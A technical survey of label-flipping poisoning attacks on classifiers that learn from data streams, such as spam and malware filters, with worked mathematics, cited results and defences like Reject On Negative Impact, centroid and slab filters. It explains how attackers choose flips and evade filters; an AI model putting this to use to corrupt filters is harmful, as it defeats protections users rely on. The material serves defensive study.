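# Defences against label poisoning in classifiers that learn from streaming data

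## Classifiers that learn from a stream, and attacks on their labels

A streaming classifier updates its parameters on each labelled example, or each small batch, as it arrives, usually without going back to old data. Typical uses are spam filtering, malware detection, fraud checks and network intrusion detection, where what the classifier must detect keeps changing. Label poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training labels to change what a classifier learns. With two classes, this means flipping labels, such as marking spam as legitimate mail or the reverse. An attacker who can flip labels in a stream can influence the classifier's decisions while people are relying on it, and the defender has to judge the labels as they arrive.

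Gmail's spam filter gets some of its labels from users. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), an early account by Google engineers, described a system that kept running counts of spam and legitimate mail for each sending address and domain, and turned them into a reputation score. Some of these counts came from users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Anyone with an account can click, and spammers were already opening accounts by the thousand. Years later, *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported that advanced spammer groups regularly flagged large amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts on the Gmail filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gave no figure for how much these attempts changed the filter.

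Some attackers can corrupt labels without submitting any themselves. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus engines, or from services such as VirusTotal that pool the verdicts of many engines. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, changed a few bytes in a file so that the antivirus verdict flipped, while the file still looked almost the same to a detector trained downstream. Developers then receive the wrong label through the normal channel. The attacker chooses which labels to flip so that particular programs are misclassified. The victims train on collected datasets, so the study does not test the attack on a live stream. New malware appears too quickly for people to check the labels by hand. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, cite an estimate of 560,000 new samples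 a day.

### How the classifier updates itself

The standard learning rule in the theory is online gradient descent. On each example the learner takes one small step that would have made its error on that example smaller:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the vector of weights before example $t$, $x_t$ holds the example's features, $y_t$ is its label, $\ell$ is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. For logistic regression with labels +1 and −1 the loss is $\log(1+\exp(-y\,\theta^\top x))$, and the update works out as

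$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{y_t x_t}{1+\exp(y_t\,\theta_t^\top x_t)}$$

Suppose the model gives an example the score $\theta_t^\top x_t = 2$, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for class +1. If the label is +1, the fraction multiplies $x_t$ by 0.12. If an attacker has flipped the label to −1, it multiplies $x_t$ by −0.88, so the step is about seven times as long and in the wrong direction. The more confident the model is in the correct label, the larger the step a flipped label causes. The mismatch between the flipped label and the prediction also makes the flip easier to detect, so many defences compute a suspicion score, which measures how badly the arriving label fits the model, its neighbours or past data.

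Under this formula, an example with features $-x$ and label $y$ produces the same step as one with features $x$ and label $-y$. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, used this symmetry to leave all labels unchanged and optimise only the features. For a linear classifier, an attacker who can set features freely can therefore reproduce the effect of any label flip, and can also do more damage.

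Many systems update on mini-batches, averaging the gradient over perhaps 32 examples before taking a step. One flipped label then contributes 1/32 of the step, but batching doesn't change the attacker's share of the whole stream. The Hoeffding tree, the standard incremental tree, instead keeps class counts in its leaves and splits a leaf once a statistical bound gives enough confidence in the best feature to split on. Flipped labels enter those counts and can cause a bad split, which stays unless the tree also monitors its nodes for change, as the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree does.

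### Testing on a stream, and concept drift

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual constraints: one pass over the data, very little time and memory per example, and a model that can predict at any moment. Test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation takes examples in the order they arrive. The model predicts from the features, and when the label arrives, it is used to score the prediction and then to train the model. Researchers usually add a sliding window or a fading factor so that recent performance counts for more.

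Poisoning makes this procedure unreliable, because it scores each prediction against a label that may have been flipped. Researchers who flip the labels themselves can exclude the poisoned examples from the score. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) does this by counting errors only on clean examples. An operator can't, because they don't know which labels were flipped.

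Accuracy can also mislead when one class dominates. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, replaced labels at random in a stored set of network traffic from Internet of Things devices (everyday objects with a network connection). Their Hoeffding tree was 94.2% accurate both with no labels changed and with 40% changed, but only 5.8% accurate with all of them changed. A tree that always predicts the most common class would be expected to produce the same pattern, so the score with 40% of labels changed is poor evidence of robustness.

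Concept drift is a genuine change over time in the data or in the relation between features and labels. Cossu and colleagues distinguish real drift, after which the same item may need a different label, from virtual drift, in which new kinds of item appear but the old rules still hold. Drift can be abrupt or gradual, and old patterns can return. A burst of flipped labels looks a lot like real drift, and a drift detector that mistakes it for real drift may reset a model that still works.

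The same paper also distinguishes natural streams, where data arrive as the world produces them, from artificial ones, where a program reads a large collection piece by piece. Poisoning experiments rely heavily on artificial streams. Wang and Chaudhuri's training streams, for instance, were 400 examples long and came from a synthetic mixture and standard benchmarks of digits, clothing and spam. Such tests capture the effects of data order and of learning in one pass, but they leave out labels that arrive late and most effects of real drift.

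### Kinds of wrong label

Careless users and tired annotators produce random label noise without intending harm. An attacker who flips labels indiscriminately to lower overall accuracy may produce data that look the same. Nwokoye and colleagues used an attack of this kind, which changed only the labels and drew each replacement class uniformly at random. Tests that use only such attacks measure only a defence's resistance to random noise.

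Flips aimed at one class, by contrast, all push the decision boundary in the same direction. In the Gmail campaigns, attackers labelled spam as "not spam". Attackers also flip labels the other way. Yang and colleagues use the term "defamation" for getting harmless software labelled as malware, and Bursztein described people abusing feedback tools to have a competitor's content penalised. Attacks on one class can leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged, which makes them hard to notice.

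Some attackers craft the features as well as the labels. Dolejš and colleagues padded malware with pieces of harmless programs before it entered the training set labelled as benign. Wang and Chaudhuri compared crafted features with plain label flips placed at the start, at the end or at random positions in the stream. The best crafted attack did more harm than any of the three flipping strategies. Many defences for online learning have been evaluated only against this stronger kind of attacker, so applying their results to pure label poisoning requires some care.

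### What the attacker may know and do

In Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 paper, both the semi-online and the fully online attacker can see the future stream. The semi-online attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, can modify up to $K$ examples, and cares only about the final classifier. The fully online attacker aims for high error summed over every step. A year later, Wang and colleagues narrowed the second definition so that a fully online attacker knows the stream only up to the present and can act only at positions fixed beforehand. The later definition is more useful because real attackers, such as spammers, cannot see future data.

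Knowing the order of the stream helps an attacker a good deal. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the semi-online attacks that searched for the best positions to poison concentrated near the end of the stream, where few clean examples remain to undo the damage. When the learning rate fell fast, they concentrated at the start, because the first updates are the largest.

An adaptive attacker watches the model or the defence as it learns and adjusts the next poisoned example. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, modelled this with a coin toss at every step. With a fixed probability the learner receives the attacker's example, and otherwise it draws one from the clean distribution:

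$$z_t \sim p\,\delta(z_t^{\text{adv}}) + (1-p)\,P^{\text{data}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the arriving example with its label, and $\delta$ puts all the probability on the point the attacker picked after seeing every earlier state of the model. The poisoning level $p$ is the share of arriving examples that the attacker has altered. The attacker can craft features as well as falsify labels, within a permitted set. An adaptive attacker restricted to labels would look at the current weights and the arriving example, then decide whether its label is worth flipping.

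These categories overlap. Wang and colleagues' fully online attacks computed each poisoned example from the current weights, so they were also adaptive. In all three papers, the attacker fully knows the learning rule and any defence, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Real attackers usually know less, but they rarely know nothing. Taylor and colleagues mention, for example, spammers who regularly test whether their messages get delivered.

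### Why a stream is harder to defend

A defender with a fixed dataset can train on all of it, drop the examples that fit badly and train again. This is mostly impossible with a stream, because the learner processes each example once and must accept or reject it before the next one arrives. Each update also starts from the previous weights, so a flipped label that goes undetected continues to affect the model after the example is gone, until enough clean examples reduce its effect.

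The data that the defender compares against may be poisoned too. Wang and colleagues computed the class averages for two of their filters from a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the attacker cannot alter. The filters depend heavily on that assumption, which weakens over time. The trusted set goes out of date as the data drift, and refreshing it from the stream gives the attacker a chance to poison it. Some systems keep a replay buffer of old examples and train on them again at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that one corrupted entry in the buffer affects every later update.

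Finally, true labels may arrive late or never. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines verification latency as the time between an example's arrival and its label's, which is infinite if the label never comes. Gmail users label only the filter's mistakes, and many never label anything. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail, even if no attacker tampers with the labels. Where labels arrive late but in bulk, as they can in fraud detection, a system can hold examples in chunks until their labels arrive, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes. This gives a defence some time to compare labels with one another, but the model is less up to date.

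### What the defender can do

The defender has four possible actions, and most of them fit into the update formula with two changes:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, w_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, \tilde{y}_t)$$

The weight $w_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{y}_t$ is the label that the model actually learns from.

- Reject the example, so that $w_t = 0$. The model learns nothing from it, true or false.
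- Relabel it: $\tilde{y}_t$ becomes the label that the defence believes to be true, and the model learns from that.
- Ask an annotator, and use the answer as $\tilde{y}_t$. Gomes and colleagues caution that a human expert may answer too slowly, and that under drift the example may be out of date by then. Most research on querying annotators assumes an instant reply, according to *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022).
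- Limit the effect that any example can have, without deciding whether its label is false. Bursztein recommends capping how many examples each user can contribute, or shrinking $w_t$ as a user's reports pile up. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest predicting with the average of many recent weight vectors, so that no few examples dominate.

The first three actions need a suspicion threshold, the value of the score beyond which the defence acts. Two rates describe how well the defence separates poisoned examples from clean ones. The detection rate $r$ is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of clean examples it flags.

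Dolejš and colleagues provide realistic values. Their filter consisted of three tree-based models, each looking at different features of a file, and it let a file through only if all three agreed. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily modified poisoned files and kept 84.5% of the clean data, so $r = 0.956$ and $f = 0.155$. The attacker crafted features as well as relying on false labels, and the test covered a single round of retraining. Applied to 1,000 arriving examples at a poisoning level of 5%, those rates give these counts:

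| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Clean | 147 | 803 | 950 |

Three quarters of the flagged examples are clean, even though the filter misses almost no poison. Under rejection, which Dolejš and colleagues used, the model never learns from 147 good examples. If a two-class defence with the same rates instead relabelled everything it flagged, each of the 147 would become a false correction, a clean label that the defence wrongly changes. The model would then learn from 149 wrong labels, compared with the 50 that the attacker planted. With more than two classes, a defence can also correctly flag a poisoned label but replace it with another wrong one, an error that neither $r$ nor $f$ measures.

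## What flipped labels do to a classifier that keeps learning

When a logistic regression gives an example a score of 2, a flipped label makes the step about seven times as long as the true label would. A model with a single weight shows where that ratio comes from. Take a weight $\theta = 1$, a feature $x = 2$, a true label of +1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the label arrives intact, the weight changes by

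$$0.1 \times \frac{2}{1+e^{2}} = +0.024$$

If an attacker has flipped the label to −1, the weight changes by

$$-0.1 \times \frac{2}{1+e^{-2}} = -0.176$$

The exact ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The exponent is the margin, $m = y\,\theta^\top x$: the model's score multiplied by the true label, which is large when the model is confidently right. Dividing the length of the flipped step by that of the clean one gives

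$$\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{-m}} = e^{m}$$

so the ratio grows exponentially with the margin. Keeping the same feature and learning rate but varying the weight gives these steps:

| Weight | Margin | Step with true label | Step with flipped label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.100 | −0.100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.054 | −0.146 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.024 | −0.176 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.004 | −0.196 | 55 |

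Flips on confidently classified points do the most harm because clean examples undo them so slowly. At a margin of 2, one flip lowers the weight from 1 to 0.824, and the learner needs seven clean copies of the example to restore it. At a margin of 4, it needs about 45. The immediate damage is limited, though, because the clean and flipped steps differ by 0.2 in every row, which is the learning rate times the feature. A flip therefore shifts the update by the same amount whatever the model's confidence, and only the recovery time differs.

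Suppose the same example keeps arriving and 12% of its copies have flipped labels. At a weight of 1, each flipped copy lowers the weight by 0.176 and each correct copy raises it by 0.024. These steps cancel on average, since 0.12 × 0.176 is about 0.88 × 0.024, so the weight stays near 1 and the model stays 88% confident in the correct class. Random flips at poisoning level $p$ keep the model's confidence on such an example at about $1-p$, so it still picks the correct class until $p$ passes one half.

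### Random flips shrink the weights by 1 − 2p

For a linear classifier with squared loss, the same thing happens to all the weights at once. The learner minimises the average of $(\theta^\top x - y)^2$, with labels +1 and −1, and classifies by the sign of $\theta^\top x$. If an attacker flips each label independently with probability $p$, an example whose true label is $y$ arrives with an average label of

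$$(1-p)\,y + p\,(-y) = (1-2p)\,y$$

The best weights depend on the labels only through the average product of features and label:

$$\theta^{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[x\,y]$$

Flipping labels at rate $p$ changes the learned weights to $(1-2p)\,\theta^{\text{clean}}$. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, used this argument to prove that the classifier makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels when $p$ is below 0.5. The weights keep 80% of their length at $p = 0.1$ and 20% at $p = 0.4$. They are zero at $p = 0.5$, and above that they point the opposite way, so every decision reverses.

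The theorem concerns the best weights for unlimited data. Online gradient descent only fluctuates around those weights. The best weights shrink as $p$ rises, but the fluctuations caused by individual examples don't shrink with them, so a streaming classifier can start making mistakes well before half the labels are wrong.

Most other losses lack the guarantee. Manwani and Sastry examined losses including hinge and exponential loss, and concluded that only squared loss and 0-1 loss tolerate uniform random flips. The 0-1 loss counts errors and is very hard to minimise. A noise-tolerant loss can still produce a bad classifier. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives a correctly labelled dataset, with classes that a line can separate, on which a classifier trained with squared loss gets only half the examples right. Squared loss still counts as noise-tolerant here because noise would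 not make the classifier any worse.

The guarantee also fails when some examples are more likely to be flipped than others, and an attacker has good reason to target flips this way. Suppose we fit a line with an intercept to equal numbers of positive examples at $x = 1$ and negative examples at $x = -1$. Randomly flipping 20% of all labels leaves the decision boundary at 0. If an attacker makes the same number of flips only among the positives, 40% of them are labelled negative. The average label at $x = 1$ drops to 0.2, the average at $x = -1$ stays at −1, and the boundary moves to 0.67. If the attacker flips half the positives, which is 25% of all labels, the boundary reaches the positive examples, whereas random flips would have to reach 50% of all labels to do as much damage.

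### An attacker who watches the learner

Random flips require no knowledge of the model, but the attacker in *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) sees the learner's current weights. This attacker intercepts each batch before it reaches the learner and changes only the labels, choosing the changes to harm the learner. The learner uses each batch once, in order, though the researchers generated the stream themselves.

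True labels $y$ are real numbers here, and their sign gives the class. The attacker wants the learner to predict a target label $y^*$ for each input, and mixes the two:

$$y^{\dagger} = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^*$$

At $a = 0$ the label is clean, and at $a = 1$ it equals the target. Most of the analysis applies one value of $a$ to the whole batch, which moves every label part of the way to the target instead of fully flipping a few. An attacker who wants to reverse every decision sets $y^* = -y$, which makes the perturbed label $(1-2a)\,y$. On average, this therefore has the same effect on a linear learner as flipping a random share $p = a$ of the labels.

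The attacker's cost function penalises larger changes. For each batch, the cost is $\tfrac12 C E a^2$ plus half the average squared gap between the learner's predictions and the target labels, where $E$ is the average squared gap between the target labels and the true ones. $C$ is called the cost of action. A higher $C$ penalises changes more, so $1/C$ measures the strength of the attack.

Let $d$ be the learner's relative distance from the truth, which is 0 when it reproduces the true labels and 1 when it reproduces the target. With very large batches and a constant shift, a linear learner settles at $d = a$. The attacker's two costs then add up to $\tfrac12 E\,[(1-a)^2 + C a^2]$, which is smallest at

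$$d = a = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

Margiotta and colleagues reached this steady state by solving the attacker's full control problem over an unlimited future.

When the attacker wants every decision reversed, the learner's weights end at $(1-2d)$ times their clean values, the same form as with random flips. At $C = 3$ the distance $d$ is 0.25 and the weights are half their clean length, but no decision has changed. At $C = 1$ the weights are zero. Once $C$ falls below 1 they point the other way, and accuracy drops at once from 100% to 0%. (The paper's printed formula for accuracy gives the opposite result, but its graphs show the collapse as $C$ falls.) The weights change smoothly, but accuracy jumps because it depends only on the sign of the score. An operator who watches accuracy therefore gets no warning as the attack nears the threshold.

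### The greedy attack and the size of the batch

The greedy attacker doesn't know the future stream, looks only one update ahead, and minimises the cost of the present change plus a weighted estimate of how far the learner will then be from the target. For a linear learner with $D$ features and batches of $B$ examples, the result for a small learning rate is approximately

$$a = \frac{1}{C E D B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[(\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i\big]\big[(\theta^{\text{clean}}-\theta^*)^\top x_i\big]$$

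where $\theta^*$ holds the target weights. Each term multiplies the learner's disagreement with the target on an example by the true function's disagreement with it. When the attacker wants every decision reversed, both are large for examples far from the boundary, so the largest changes go to labels that the model predicts most confidently.

The greedy attacker's success depends heavily on the weight it gives the next update. In the theory this weight is $D$ divided by the learning rate, which is 50 with the settings used for the linear simulations. With a well-chosen weight, the greedy attacker's running cost was only just above that of a clairvoyant attacker who knew the entire stream. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) had found a greedy attacker much less effective. Theirs minimised only the current step's cost and did barely better than no attack on ten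 datasets, while attackers who planned further ahead often did nearly as well as a clairvoyant one. Their attackers altered features instead of labels, in streams sampled at random from fixed datasets. Both results suggest that a streaming attacker needs to take the learner's future state into account but doesn't need to know the future data.

For greedy attacks on normally distributed inputs, Margiotta and colleagues derived an average distance of

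$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{B}{B+2}\,C+1}$$

At $C = 1$ this works out as follows, with the average shift taken from a companion formula in the same paper:

| Batch size | Distance $d$ | Average shift $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With batches of one, the attacker moves the learner further than in the limit of large batches, while changing the labels half as much. The attacker can save the changes for the examples that move the weights most, because one shift doesn't have to suit a whole batch on average. Larger batches don't protect against an attacker who can set each label's shift separately, because the distance then stays at 0.75 for any batch size.

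Limiting how many labels the attacker can reach helps much more. If the attacker can alter only a share $p$ of each large batch, the penalty on its actions effectively rises from $C$ to $C/p$. At $C = 1$ and $p = 0.05$, the distance falls to about 0.05. Getting halfway to the target would then require $C = 0.05$ and labels pushed ten times as far as the target label. The theory puts no limit on $a$, but a plain two-class label can't move further than a full flip. The collapse therefore assumes an attacker who can alter every label, and it shouldn't be used to predict the effect of 5% poisoning.

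Margiotta and colleagues then ran greedy attacks on classifiers of real images, which had to tell the digit 1 from 7 in MNIST (handwritten digits) or cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For the digits, they attacked a logistic regression and LeNet, a small neural network, and trained all the weights. For the photographs, they used two larger pretrained networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and trained only the last layer. They turned the fixed datasets into streams of new images by rotating images at random by up to 10 degrees. The attack started only after the learner had converged on clean labels, and $a$ stayed between 0 and 1.

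Accuracy collapsed in all four models once the penalty on the attacker's actions was low enough, and batch size affected how far every model was from the truth. With small batches, accuracy fell steeply but gradually, because the sudden jump occurs only in the limit of very large batches. The LeNet results come from single runs, while the others average ten streams of 100,000 batches each. None of the models had a defence. The images arrived in no meaningful order, so we can't tell from these experiments how drift would interact with the attack.

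### Label-only attacks on fixed datasets

More recent studies measure the harm from an attacker who may flip only a limited number of labels, but most train on fixed datasets. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) comes closest to a streaming attack. Its attacker sees the model and its gradients in every round, can write to a share $k$ of the training batch, and may flip a share $b$ of the labels within reach, so the poisoning level is at most $kb$. However, the learner makes 200 passes over the same data and may see an example with a different label each time.

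The attacker ranks the possible flips by how far each would turn the averaged gradient away from its clean direction, then makes the highest-ranked flips the budget allows. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this is the best choice in any single round for a linear classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, though not over the whole of training. The ranking depends on whether an example's features line up with the direction in which the model is learning, and not on the model's confidence. In the two-class case, flipping a label changes that example's gradient by exactly its feature vector, which is the constant gap of 0.2 in the worked example.

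On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report substantial harm with only 5% of labels altered. The same rule also worked against a two-layer neural network. In a simpler test on the digits 0 and 1, flipping a small share of a large pool of labels often did more damage than flipping most of a small pool, for the same total number of flips. This matters for systems such as spam filters, where an attacker may be able to see far more messages than they can relabel.

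Random flips do less harm, and how much depends on the model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave a random share of 8,000 training images a randomly chosen wrong label and left the images alone. They trained two linear models and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Accuracy on 2,000 clean test images, in per cent, was:

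| Data and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

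An SVM (support vector machine) looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The linear models lost between 5 and 7 points at a poisoning level of 20%, while the forest lost less than one. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so a difference of under a point could easily be chance, but the gap between the forest and the linear models is much too large to be explained by chance.

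The forest's stability may not carry over to a stream. Nwokoye and colleagues, in whose study a dominant class masked a Hoeffding tree's failure, also tested streaming ensembles without a defence. With 40% of labels replaced at random, the accuracy of an adaptive random forest fell from 94.2% to 83.9%. Two other ensembles, leveraging bagging and streaming random patches, fell from around 90% or more to 19.1% and 28.6%. The comparison is loose because the poisoning level was twice Khan and Abusaqer's highest. Random flips alone also do not easily explain the two lowest scores. If the task has two classes, as the figures suggest, the common class would still hold about 59% of the labels after the attack, and a model that always predicted it would still be right 94% of the time.

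### When the attacker wants only one class

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested how few flipped labels make a classifier fail on a single class, using about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. The dataset is fixed, and the main attack changed only labels, relabelling randomly chosen truck recordings as cars. With 48 flips, or 0.5% of the dataset, a neural network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

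The attack was larger than the 0.5% figure suggests, because only about 182 training recordings were of trucks and the attacker relabelled roughly 26% of them. Cars made up 84% of the data, so a model that always answered "car" would score about 84%, less than four points below the clean model. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The highest setting supposedly flipped 192 truck labels, more than the training set contained. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, unless other classes improved. Accuracy was exactly 87.6% before and after, which suggests that the clean model may have been poor at recognising trucks to begin with.

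But Dahme's main argument doesn't depend on those numbers. If a class makes up a share $\beta$ of the examples and the attack affects only that class, even misclassifying every example in it lowers overall accuracy by at most $\beta$. For a class that makes up 1% of the examples, the drop is at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

Flipping labels in only one class can also have no visible effect until the share of flipped labels passes a threshold. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), researchers relabelled network attacks as harmless traffic in the fixed training set of a small quantum classifier (one that runs partly on a quantum computer or a simulation of one). With 5% or 10% of the attack labels flipped, the classifier still caught every attack in the test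 set. With 15% flipped (170 labels), it missed 38.7% of the attacks. False alarms also fell, because the model had shifted towards answering "harmless", and an operator could easily mistake that drop for an improvement.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect attacks on one class. Test-then-train evaluation even scores some errors as correct, such as when an attacker has relabelled a truck as a car and the model calls it a car. Recall for each class, the share of its true members that the model recognises, is far more sensitive, but to compute it the operator needs examples of the rare class whose labels the attacker hasn't touched. Trucks make up 2.7% of the examples, so a window of 1,000 arriving examples would contain only about 27 of them.

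## Rejecting suspicious examples before they are learned

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed testing each message before a spam filter learns from it (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). They worked with SpamBayes, which scores a message by how often its words have appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Their attacker sent spam containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Once SpamBayes had learned these messages as spam, it treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, one version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

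The defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures the harm that each new message would do:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the initial pool of mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more validation messages the filter gets wrong when it has seen the new message.
4. Repeat with four more draws, average the counts, and reject the message if the average harm is too large.

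Training on any dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those values caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven attack variants. The attack messages were correctly labelled as spam, and their crafted text caused the harm. The mail came from a stored collection, not a live stream.

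Each message requires ten training runs and 500 classifications. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, object that the method scales poorly. At the 560,000 new malware samples a day that Dolejš and colleagues cite, it would need about 65 training runs every second. Nelson and colleagues kept the runs short by training on only 20 messages, but adding any message to so small a set has a large effect. Each validation set held about 25 legitimate messages, and adding even a harmless spam message could make the filter misclassify nearly a fifth of them. With thousands of training messages, adding one more would change the filter so little that the defender would need a far larger validation set to measure the effect.

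The test also failed against attacks aimed at a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker fills spam with words likely to appear in that email. The validation messages come from past mail, so they may show no harm.

Later filters avoid retraining by computing a suspicion score directly from the arriving example. Five scores recur in the literature:

| Score | Formula | Computed from |
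|---|---|---|
| Input norm | $\lVert x \rVert$ | Features |
| Distance to centroid | $\lVert x-\mu_y \rVert$ | Features, label, class averages |
| Slab score | $\lvert (\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top (x-\mu_y) \rvert$ | Features, label, class averages |
| Probability of the given label | $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Features, label, current model |
| Influence | $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x,y) \rVert$ | Features, label, current model, past data |

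The centroid $\mu_y$ is the average feature vector of the class given by the label, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. High values are suspicious, except for the probability, where low values are suspicious.

### Input norm and distance to the centroid

The norm filter rejects any example whose feature vector has a length, or norm, above a limit $R$. This blocks huge inputs, which would otherwise cause huge model updates. The score doesn't depend on the label, so the filter can't detect an attack that changes only labels.

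Rejecting examples whose feature vectors are longer than a limit $R$ is also weak against crafted features. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker can move an online logistic regression to almost any target weights while staying within the limit. Each poisoned example points from the current weights towards the target and shortens the remaining distance by at least a fixed fraction. If the initial distance is 1, getting within 0.01 of the target therefore takes only about twice as many examples as getting within 0.1. When $R$ is already small, halving it roughly doubles the number of examples the attacker needs, but it also removes clean data. If every clean example has length 1 and the defender sets $R$ below 1, all the clean examples are rejected and the model learns only from the attacker's.

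A filter can reject examples that are far from the centroid of their labelled class. If an example's label has been flipped, the filter compares it with the other class's centroid, which is usually further away. This works well with a few informative features but poorly with many irrelevant ones, because each irrelevant feature adds to the distance whatever the label is.

For example, suppose the centroids are 4 units apart and each feature varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 1. With two features, a threshold that accepts 95% of clean examples rejects about 96% of flipped ones. With 100 features, a typical example lies 10 units from its own centroid and 10.8 from the other, and a threshold that accepts 95% of clean examples rejects only about 30% of flipped ones.

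Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar difference between real datasets. They combined a limit on the distance to the centroid with the slab filter and gave the defender the true centroids. Their attackers added examples with harmful features and labels to a fixed training set. In the task of telling the digit 1 from 7, no attack pushed the test error above 4%, even when the number of added examples was 30% of the number of clean ones. On IMDB film reviews, adding 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more room to avoid the filter.

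### The slab score

The slab score ignores every direction except the line between the two centroids. Put the positive centroid at (3, 1) and the negative one at (−1, −1), so the difference between them is (4, 2). An example at (2, 2) arrives with its correct label, +1. Subtracting the positive centroid gives (−1, 1), and the score is

$$\lvert 4\times(-1) + 2\times 1 \rvert = 2$$

If an attacker has flipped the label to −1, the filter subtracts the negative centroid instead, which gives (3, 3) and a score of

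$$\lvert 4\times 3 + 2\times 3 \rvert = 18$$

A threshold of 10 accepts the correct label and rejects the flipped one. The two results are −2 and 18 before taking absolute values. They differ by 20, which is the squared distance between the centroids and is the same for every example. Flips are therefore easiest to detect when the classes are far apart compared with the spread within each class.

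Three more examples, all truly positive, show where the score fails:

| Example | Distance, correct label | Distance, flipped label | Slab, correct label | Slab, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 3.2 | 7.6 | 14 | 34 |
| (8, −9) | 11.2 | 12.0 | 0 | 20 |
| (1, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10 | 10 |

The example at (6, 2) lies well inside positive territory, but a threshold of 10 rejects it even with its correct label because it is too far beyond the centroid. The example at (8, −9) is far from both classes, yet its slab score is zero because its deviation is at right angles to the line. An attacker who crafts features can exploit this, while one who only flips labels can choose an example such as (1, 0), midway between the centroids, where the flip leaves both scores unchanged.

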